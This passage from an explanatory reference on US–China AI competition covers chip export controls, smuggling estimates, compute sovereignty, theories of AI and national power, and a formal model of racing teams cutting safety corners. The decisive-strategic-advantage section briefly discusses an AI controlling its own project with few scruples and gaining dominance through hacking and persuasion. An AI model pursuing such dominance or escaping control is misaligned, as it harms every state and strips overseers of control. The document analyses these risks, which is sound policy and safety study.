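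A larger reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). A rule the next month allowed officials to consider licences case by case. The Washington think tank IFP estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that up to a million chips could go to China under the rule.

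Most of the H200 chips meant for mainland China seem not to have arrived. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong by November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Washington then tightened its AI chip export restrictions again. Chinese companies that could not legally buy restricted chips had still been able to rent them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off the customers the rule covers. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit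 to China* (2026) reported that the administration was divided over chip sales and announced the rule in the week of Trump's visit to China.

As of December 2026, the United States bars China from buying its best chips, allows the sale of older ones for a fee, and licenses the rental of chips abroad. China rejects many of the chips it is allowed to buy.

### How much gets through

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

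Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most careful public estimate of how much compute has been smuggled into China. It combines two methods. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and press investigations, discounts the weaker allegations, and scales the result up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market dealers in China by the volume each might handle, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

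The range is wide because the first method depends on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumed this share was about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is weak evidence. The two methods also share some of the same cases, so their agreement supports the estimate less than it seems to.

Trade statistics provide a partial check on estimates of chip smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research company SemiAnalysis puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, nearly nine times the power of Horinger. American officials are now interested in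 ways to verify a chip's location, which Tavenner discusses in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

Chinese factories have filled less of the gap left by export controls than headlines about domestic chips suggest. Domestic suppliers' share of China's AI chip market passed 50% in 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). However, the controls had already shrunk that market. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, giving Huawei less than 4% of Nvidia's total computing power.

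Memory supply limits Huawei's chip output most. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips contain foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and that the stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. After that, processors become the main limit, because Huawei's manufacturing partner cannot buy the best lithography machines. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030.

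DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If Epoch AI's production figures are right, that one order would take half of the 950DTs Huawei can make in 2026. The tools for programming Chinese chips are also unstable and full of bugs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

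Renting compute was the easiest way around the controls while it lasted, and Epoch AI's smuggling total doesn't include it. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the November rule, which suggests that renting was happening on a large scale. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may now train their models at home and run them abroad.

Stealing a finished model would get around chip controls altogether, whereas distillation makes up for only part of a chip shortage. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving millions of users would still take thousands, so a stolen model would be more useful to an intelligence agency than to a company competing with Google for customers.

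### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up self-sufficiency?

Supporters of chip export controls point to China's limited chip production. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's output. It also estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint" on China's AI progress.

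Opponents reply that a country cut off from a supplier will replace it. They argue that every chip Nvidia cannot sell in China is a sale for Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips and gain programmers who learn its software. Some evidence supports this. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and have begun to train them, and considers a future in which the world's AI developers build around Chinese hardware.

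IFP answers that Huawei's problem is supply. Controls on chip-making equipment limit Huawei's output, so it already has more customers than it can serve, and Beijing would guarantee it a market whatever Washington did. The Hong Kong stockpile supports this argument. An H200 performs calculations about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in storage equal roughly two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output in computing power. A government that leaves so many chips in warehouses during a shortage has evidently put self-sufficiency, or its bargaining position, ahead of getting chips quickly. Beijing made technological self-reliance a national goal in 2015, seven years before the main chip controls.

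The argument about self-sufficiency is much stronger against restrictions on chips than against those on equipment and memory. Selling China chips might have kept it dependent if it had been willing to buy them in quantity, but selling it lithography machines would only help it do without American chips. The equipment controls look likely to hold back Chinese production until about 2030. After that the forecast is much less certain, because Huawei plans to make up for its older manufacturing by stacking layers of circuits, and a determined state will have had more than a decade to build its own machines.

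It is harder to show that the lead in chips has produced a comparable lead in models. The United States has about seven times China's compute. By the formula from the previous section, and assuming that the ratio carries over to individual developers, this lead would last about 11 months against a follower whose effective compute grows ninefold a year. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail by less than that. Smuggling, renting and distillation account for some of the difference, as does the use of American compute to serve hundreds of millions of users as well as to train models. The controls have clearly reduced how much AI China can run. There is weaker evidence that they have reduced the quality of its best models, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with ten times the chips.

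### State money and the cost of keeping up

ABC News reports that capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and that the International Energy Agency expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026. That increase would bring the total to about $700 billion. Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

Few governments can match such sums. China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years, according to Hart. If the target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 10 million H100s, compared with 17 million worldwide at Stanford's last count. The planned investment averages roughly $106 billion a year, less than a sixth of what the five American companies were due to spend in 2026.

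Private investors widen the gap, having put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford's figures. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of China's money comes from the state. The third round of its main chip fund, which Beijing set up in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Still, Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so Chinese developers have less income to reinvest and depend more on funding from the state and their parent companies.

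The Gulf monarchies have money and energy but no chip industry. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX was one of the first investors in Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund owns Humain, a company that builds data centres at home. Such investments bring a share of the profits and earn goodwill from the US government, which decides whether advanced chips can be exported to the Gulf.

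The bargain is uneven because a developer that loses an Emirati investor can look for a Japanese or Canadian one, while the Emirates have no second source for Nvidia's best chips. The Emirates' bargaining position improves when other money is scarce, and AI spending of a trillion dollars a year may well make it scarce. Regional wars weaken their position. After the war in Iran began in 2026, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

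The United States has also become an investor. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion in grants for semiconductor factories, and in August 2025 the Trump administration turned grants to Intel into a stake of about 10%. Domestic factories reduce American reliance on foreign ones, but Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* (2026) points out that the new plants still need Dutch lithography machines and Asian suppliers. The 25% charge on H200 sales also gives the government a financial interest in exports while it enforces the controls on them.

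### Strategic trade and AI nationalism

Economists usually advise governments against subsidising favoured industries. In the early 1980s, James Brander and Barbara Spencer developed strategic-trade theory, which describes an exception. Where high fixed costs leave room for only one or two profitable producers, a subsidy can move profits from one country to another. In Paul Krugman's 1987 example, Boeing and Airbus each decide whether to build a new plane. Each pair of numbers gives Boeing's profit first and Airbus's second.

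| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| Boeing stays out | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

If Boeing can commit first, it builds and Airbus stays out. Suppose European governments promise Airbus 10 if it builds. Airbus now earns 5 even if Boeing also builds, so it builds whatever Boeing does. Boeing expects a loss and stays out, and Airbus earns 110 for a subsidy of 10. But if the United States offers Boeing the same subsidy, both companies build, and each side pays 10 so that its company can earn 5.

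The theory fits chips better than AI models. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia have each held a dominant position for years and earned large profits. A model's advantage lasts for months before a cheaper open-weight rival appears, so a government that subsidises a model developer may capture little profit. The government also has to guess which company will win, and rival governments can copy the subsidy.

Dafoe's 2018 agenda raised the prospect of "AI nationalism", in which governments support their own AI companies and shield them from foreign competitors and buyers because they regard the industry as strategic. Profit and security are both motives, and they can conflict. The November 2026 rule costs cloud companies business for the sake of security, while the H200 deal earns money from a sale that many security specialists oppose. American policy has followed both motives within a year, so foreign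 governments have good reason to doubt how long their access will last.

### Middle powers and compute sovereignty

In practice, countries other than the United States and China have to choose which dependence to accept. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and records each country's positions, counting those held by companies headquartered there separately from those on its territory. Switzerland has nine positions through its companies and one on its territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory, including a stage of chip assembly and testing. Neither kind of position guarantees government control.

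"Compute sovereignty" is also ambiguous. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) distinguish three levels at which a country can have it: the territory where the data centre is located, the nationality of the company that runs it, and the nationality of the company that supplies the chips.

Territorial control is the easiest kind to obtain. A government can inspect a data centre within its borders, apply its privacy law there and, in an emergency, seize the building. But under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, a US court can order an American operator to hand over data it stores abroad. Hosting a data centre also doesn't guarantee that the host country will get to use it. Pilz and colleagues note that customers elsewhere can rent many of the systems in their supercomputer dataset.

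A domestic provider avoids that problem, but its chips will almost certainly be American designs made in Taiwan, and American law can still restrict how they are used. Under the November rule, a Malaysian company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia may now need the US government's permission to serve a Chinese customer. An earlier rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped that May, would have capped chip exports to most of the world, including several members of the European Union.

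Only China is seriously trying to become self-sufficient in chips, and it has had to use weaker hardware for years as a result. Europe is unlikely to follow. Europe 2031 projects that Europe will hold about 5% of the world's compute in 2031, against 15% for China and 11% for all other countries outside the United States. At that scale, a European government can realistically aim to keep hospitals, tax offices and armed forces running through a dispute with Washington. For that, it would need a modest number of chips that it owns before the dispute starts and a provider under its own law.

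The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are middle powers with a different kind of leverage, because each hosts a company that both superpowers need. None of them can use it freely, because all three rely on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure. Even so, the United States has to negotiate with the Netherlands over lithography, and it has no comparable reason to negotiate with a country that only buys chips.

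## How AI capability becomes national power

A country can have the most chips and the best models and still gain little power over other states if it uses them poorly. Scholars and strategists offer four accounts of how a lead in AI would turn into national power. They disagree about who would gain and how long the gain would last.

| Account | Source of the power | What would count against it |
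|---|---|---|
| Leading sectors | Profits and control in the AI industry itself | The profits vanish quickly or go to countries that don't lead the industry |
| Diffusion | Higher productivity across the whole economy | A country pulls ahead for decades while only a few of its companies use AI |
| Military adoption | Armed forces that reorganise to use AI well | Armies gain greatly from buying AI without changing how they work |
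| Decisive strategic advantage | A period in which no rival can stop the leader | Leads end before their holders can exploit them |

### Profits from a leading industry

Political scientists who study the rise and fall of great powers have long emphasized *leading sectors*, new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. A country that dominates one earns near-monopoly profits, which can pay for armed forces and further research. Germany's chemical industry in the late nineteenth century is a standard example.

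The United States holds the strongest position in the AI industry. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, recommends using that position for influence as well as profit. It argues that the United States can steer where AI capability spreads and base a country's access to American technology on whether its conduct suits American security interests. Like the argument for subsidies, this one is stronger for chips than for models, because a lead in models fades sooner.

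Even a dominant industry may be too small to change a country's rank. Suppose AI companies make up 2% of an economy and their output grows by half. National output then rises by 1%. If AI instead raises output by 5% across half the economy, national output rises by 2.5%, minus whatever users pay to foreign suppliers. The figures are invented, but they show why a country might gain more from using AI widely than from selling it.

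### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology changes the ranking of great powers when one of them spreads it through its economy faster than the others, whoever invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable.

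Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions, discussed in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with his replies. Britain led the first because it mechanised many trades at once. Mechanics' institutes taught engineering in evening lectures, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

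In the second industrial revolution, Germany had the most celebrated chemists, but it was the United States that overtook Britain. American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next and applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans did.

The third case is the most useful because the two theories predict different results. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, so under the leading-sector theory Japan should have overtaken the United States. In the early 1990s Japan's income per head peaked at around 85% of the American level, and its economy reached 71% of the size of America's. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and later in the decade productivity surged in the United States rather than Japan.

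Ding explains these outcomes by what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that give large numbers of people the engineering knowledge to apply a new technology. Every factory and office that adopts a technology needs somebody competent to install and adapt it, whereas a few brilliant researchers may be enough to invent it. On this view, an ordinary university that teaches software engineering to thousands does more for national power than an elite laboratory. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to train such people in AI, and he criticises American politicians for worrying so much about leaks of frontier research. He also thinks it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students who would add to the American supply of engineers.

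Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can estimate this early, for example by counting how many fields have patents that use a technology's vocabulary. Wei and Solingen raise the harder objection that Ding doesn't specify which training institutions work, and so risks calling them effective because diffusion happened. Ding concedes that the institutions' form has varied from one revolution to the next and says only that their function has stayed the same.

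David Kang doubts the Japanese case because Japan, with far fewer people than the United States, was never likely to match the size of the American economy, whereas China could do so with a quarter of American income per head. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population also consumes resources. His reply is reasonable, but Kang's point still weakens the case. With about half the American population, Japan would have needed roughly twice the American income per head to match total US output, so its failure to do so is only modest evidence about the role of computers.

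### Horowitz on cost and military organisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. High costs favour rich countries, but the need for organisational change can put them at a disadvantage, because the officers who run a successful military owe their rank to the old way of fighting.

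Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses the aircraft carrier to show that military power depends on how a country uses a technology as well as on having it. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals were committed to battleships and used the planes mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, with less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield and transformed naval warfare. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won the Battle of France because it had worked out how to combine them.

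Software that sorts drone video is easy for a military to adopt because it threatens nobody's career. Large swarms of cheap drones are harder to adopt because they call into question the need for the expensive aircraft and pilots around which an air force is built. Horowitz notes that the US Navy passed over an armed, stealthy drone that could fly from carriers and chose one that refuels piloted jets.

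Horowitz wrote that if military AI grew out of commercial products, it would spread fast and nobody would keep a lead for long, but if it depended on secret military research, the first country to develop it would gain more. Events since then look more like the commercial scenario, although armed forces still have to protect commercial models against hacking and connect them to their own equipment. China's army buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate drone swarms, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek.

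If both sides can buy similar models, who benefits should depend on how well each side is organised to use them. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that American companies might lead the world in breakthroughs while their own government lagged in using them because of bureaucracy and budgeting rules. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, likewise attributes the American problem with military AI to institutions and considers the technology adequate. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Rodriguez that AI makes up only about 1% of the American defence budget and that the real contest is over which military culture can absorb it. The budget share alone proves little, because software costs much less than ships.

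The theory's weakness is that flexibility is hard to measure. Horowitz tested the theory partly on terrorist groups, using a group's age as a measure of its flexibility, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argued that size would have been a better measure. If scholars can't agree on how to measure flexibility in groups they have studied for years, they will struggle to predict whether the American or the Chinese military will adapt better to AI.

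### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the fourth account in *Superintelligence* (2014). Technological rivals are often months or a few years apart. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time than that, the first project would complete the transition before the second began it. The first project would then have superhuman skill in many fields while its rivals had none, and could use that skill to keep them from catching up. If the transition took many years, several projects would go through it at the same time and probably none would dominate.

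Dafoe lists the fields where superhuman AI ability would matter most, including hacking, intelligence analysis, persuasion, strategy, engineering and AI research itself. In his 2018 research agenda, he asks readers to imagine a laboratory that expects to reach this level in some of them within 6 to 24 months.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept much of this premise but conclude that rivals would sabotage a country's AI project rather than let it gain a decisive lead.

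The Gulf War is a questionable precedent. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone could not explain the one-sided result, because Iraqi troops also made basic mistakes that let advanced weapons have their full effect. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is another awkward case, because the United States did not use its four years of monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Bostrom knew this history and thought that an AI in control of its own project might have fewer scruples and less internal disagreement than a human government.

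A lead is decisive only if its holder can turn it into dominance before the follower catches up. By the estimates given earlier, plausible leads last roughly 5 to 18 months, which is less time than a large data centre takes to build. Horowitz also doubted that any country would get far enough ahead in general AI to consolidate its position. Bostrom's supporters can reply that a superintelligence would shorten construction times, or would gain dominance through hacking and persuasion, which need no factories. This reply is coherent, but evidence from weaker systems can't show whether it is correct.

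### A model that measures power in compute

In both the diffusion and military accounts, a country's equipment does not determine its power. The model in Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) comes close to assuming that it does. Clancy works at a University of Maryland security laboratory and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US government on nuclear weapons and other security matters.

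The paper's model is a diagram of causes and effects, without equations so far. It starts with a cabinet of AI chips and the electricity and cooling water it needs, then combines cabinets into data centres and data centres into a national total. In the model, that total, measured in zettaFLOPS, determines both national power and AI sovereignty, the degree to which a country controls its own AI. One zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ operations per second, which by the paper's figures takes about 250,000 H100 chips.

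The diagram also contains feedback. As AI use grows, chips, water or power become scarce. Scarcity prompts investment, which adds capacity after a delay that differs for each input. Clancy and Naugle therefore expect AI capability to grow along an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slower as a country reaches its own limits and those of its foreign suppliers. A rival can lower these limits by attacking data centres or, less directly, by stirring up local opposition to them.

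They also propose a fuller measure that counts a country's frontier models, both the newest generation and older ones, as well as its compute. This measure expresses sovereignty as two fractions, the share of the compute and the share of the models that the country controls.

Taken literally, the assumption about compute would make the United States about seven times as powerful in AI as China. The model omits better training methods, which the paper leaves for later versions, although they may be the fastest-growing source of capability. It also omits how many companies and military units use AI, which Ding and Horowitz consider most important. The only skilled workers it includes are those who build and maintain AI. In the model, two countries with equal compute are equally powerful even if one uses its chips to run hospitals and supply its army and the other uses them to make advertisements.

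Clancy and Naugle compare AI to air power, where a small fleet of modern fighters can beat a larger one of old jets. The comparison supports their decision to count generations of models. It gives less support for using total compute, since air forces with similar planes have had very different success in combat, as in France in 1940.

Still, compute limits what a country can do with AI, even if it doesn't determine it. The Modern War Institute at West Point points out that a military needs a continuous supply of computing power to use AI for logistics or target recognition. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, interviewed by Faster, Please!, also treats compute as central to the balance of power. The model's focus on physical targets has also proved justified. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and debris from another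 drone damaged a third in Bahrain.

### Which countries use AI

The United States leads the world in compute but not in the share of people who use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th with 28%, and China was close to the world average of about 16%. Microsoft based the estimates on activity on its own products and adjusted them for countries where fewer people use those products, so the estimate for China is probably among the less reliable.

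These figures count people who use AI at all, whereas Ding's theory is about businesses that use it to produce more. Company surveys are a closer measure of that. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, ranging from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Companies in all these countries could buy the same American models, so access can't explain the difference. Skills, wealth and the mix of industries are more likely causes.

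Ding uses cloud computing to gauge how widely AI is spreading in China, since many companies get their AI through the cloud. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (from his newsletter ChinAI, May 2026), he reports that Chinese businesses adopt cloud services at half the American rate, even though China has giant cloud companies. He calls this a diffusion deficit. Beijing appears to see the problem. According to testimony to Congress reproduced in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level AI than about putting AI to work across industry and services.

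Adoption data show that owning AI and using it are separate achievements, but not yet that using it brings power. Ding argues that a general-purpose technology takes decades to raise productivity, so events in 2025 and 2026 can't refute him. Drezner sees this timescale as a practical problem because few politicians plan that far ahead.

### American companies and Chinese models

Some American companies have chosen Chinese open-weight models. Ding notes that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offers subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Perplexity previously offered a version of DeepSeek-R1 with the censorship trained out. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

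This is a problem for the leading-sector account, because a developer earns nothing directly when a company downloads its model for free. An American company that uses the model keeps most of the benefit. By Ding's reasoning, cheap Chinese models strengthen the American economy as long as American companies use them well.

China gains some influence as programmers abroad get used to its models, and users may absorb the political omissions built into them. But Beijing cannot switch off a model that somebody has already downloaded, whereas Washington can stop a shipment of chips. China's leverage comes mainly from its ability to withhold future versions. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary, which would bring in more money but give foreign users less reason to depend on Chinese models.

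China's influence may be stronger where people can't afford the alternatives to Chinese models. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. If Chinese companies also build the data centres there, Beijing will be able to shut them down.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the length of a cyber lead

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws that month than in all of 2025.

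In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) calls Mythos the most powerful cyber weapon in history and says it can find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. He also cites reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive operations. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), is more measured. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear practical gain in the ability to find them.

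The argument for decisive strategic advantage should be strongest in hacking. An AI can attack a network without waiting for a new factory or regiment, and Scharre expects AI to spread faster in cyberwarfare than in physical warfare. If China had been first to develop a model capable of such attacks, it could have searched American power grids and water systems for weaknesses before anyone knew to look for them.

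The lead was still short. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. By October, half a year after Mythos, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could produce the Firefox attacks described earlier. This doesn't prove that the Chinese model equalled Mythos, because attacking a flaw that a repair has already revealed is easier than discovering one. A state's spies could enter many networks during a half-year lead, but the state would have far too little time to subdue a great power.

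How much an intelligence agency or a defender gains in that half year depends partly on organisation. Anthropic's partners had to check the flaws, write repairs and persuade users to install them. A country whose hospitals update their computers once a year gets little protection from an early repair. Ding also observes that many of Firefox's systems were already fairly well defended, and he is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

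### Anthropic's two scenarios and Ding's reply

Anthropic published its *2028* paper in May 2026 to persuade American policymakers that they had little time to secure a lead over China. In the paper's first scenario, the United States tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, most of the world uses them, and Washington has more leverage over Beijing on trade and AI safety. In the second scenario, the United States takes no further action. Chinese models trail by only a few months, China puts them to use faster, and its cheap data centres spread through poorer countries.

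Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which would limit its Chinese competitors' access to chips, protect its own models from imitation and promote American AI abroad. That interest is a reason to examine the paper's assumptions, though it doesn't make the paper wrong.

Anthropic's range for the lead is plausible only if China improves much more slowly than the frontier does now. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States 11 times China's compute. By the formula used earlier, a lead of that size would last about 26 months if the follower's effective compute tripled each year, 13 months if it grew ninefold and 7 months if it grew fiftyfold.

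Anthropic's claim that a government can put a new AI capability into military use "in weeks, not years" is more doubtful. Ding answers that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and little through spectacular weapons. He adds that Anthropic supports the claim by discussing the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Anthropic's paper, which treats adoption as a contest that China could win even with slightly worse models. If adopting a new capability took only weeks, the slower country would soon catch up.

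Ding also rejects the choice between two futures. He argues that parity in models would not by itself make China better at using them, and that China's record with cloud computing suggests the opposite. He also argues that parity would not necessarily spread dictatorship, any more than the internet spread democracy. He points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the company now gives 2028 as the date.

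Ding's reply is weakest where it relies on technologies that people had to install. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be different because it can replace the workers who would otherwise spread it. Ding admits this is possible, but cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising it. He infers that a whole economy would need much longer to adjust. But the team reorganised itself within a single project, which is very fast compared with electrification, and software companies may be the first of many to do so.

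How soon AI changes the balance of power affects what governments should do now. If it happens within two years, a temporary lead in chips could be worth a great deal, even if securing it pushes China to build its own. If it takes a decade or more, Ding argues, the benefit shrinks and the drawback grows, because China would have time to become self-sufficient before the lead made a difference.

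## Why rival states race and when racing raises the risk

Dafoe defines a technology race as a contest in which a competitor gains a lot from being ahead of the others, however advanced its own technology is. A race dynamic arises when rivals pursue those gains by sacrificing safety or other values for speed.

The security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, partly explains why rival states race. A state that arms only to protect itself makes its rivals less safe. They arm in response, and the first state ends up no safer, although nobody wanted to attack. AI is especially prone to this because outsiders can't easily tell what a large cluster of chips is for. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

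In an ordinary arms race, the main dangers are war and wasted money. A race to develop a dangerous new technology adds the risk of an accident that harms everyone, including states that never took part.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this added risk. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

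A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 4, the lead that the best possible team has over the worst is four times what any team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

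Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team's expected gain is εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). Similar reasoning gives the results for better-informed teams.

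| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

The first formula for the risk of disaster applies when µ is below en, and above that the risk is zero. The second applies when µ is below en − e + 1, and above that the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ]. In the third, the last term is omitted when µ is below e.

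The percentages below are this reference's own calculations from these formulas.

| Teams | µ | e | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The risk is lower when enmity (e) is lower and when skill matters more than recklessness (a higher µ). Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when µ is high and teams know only their own capability. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team seldom beats four others.

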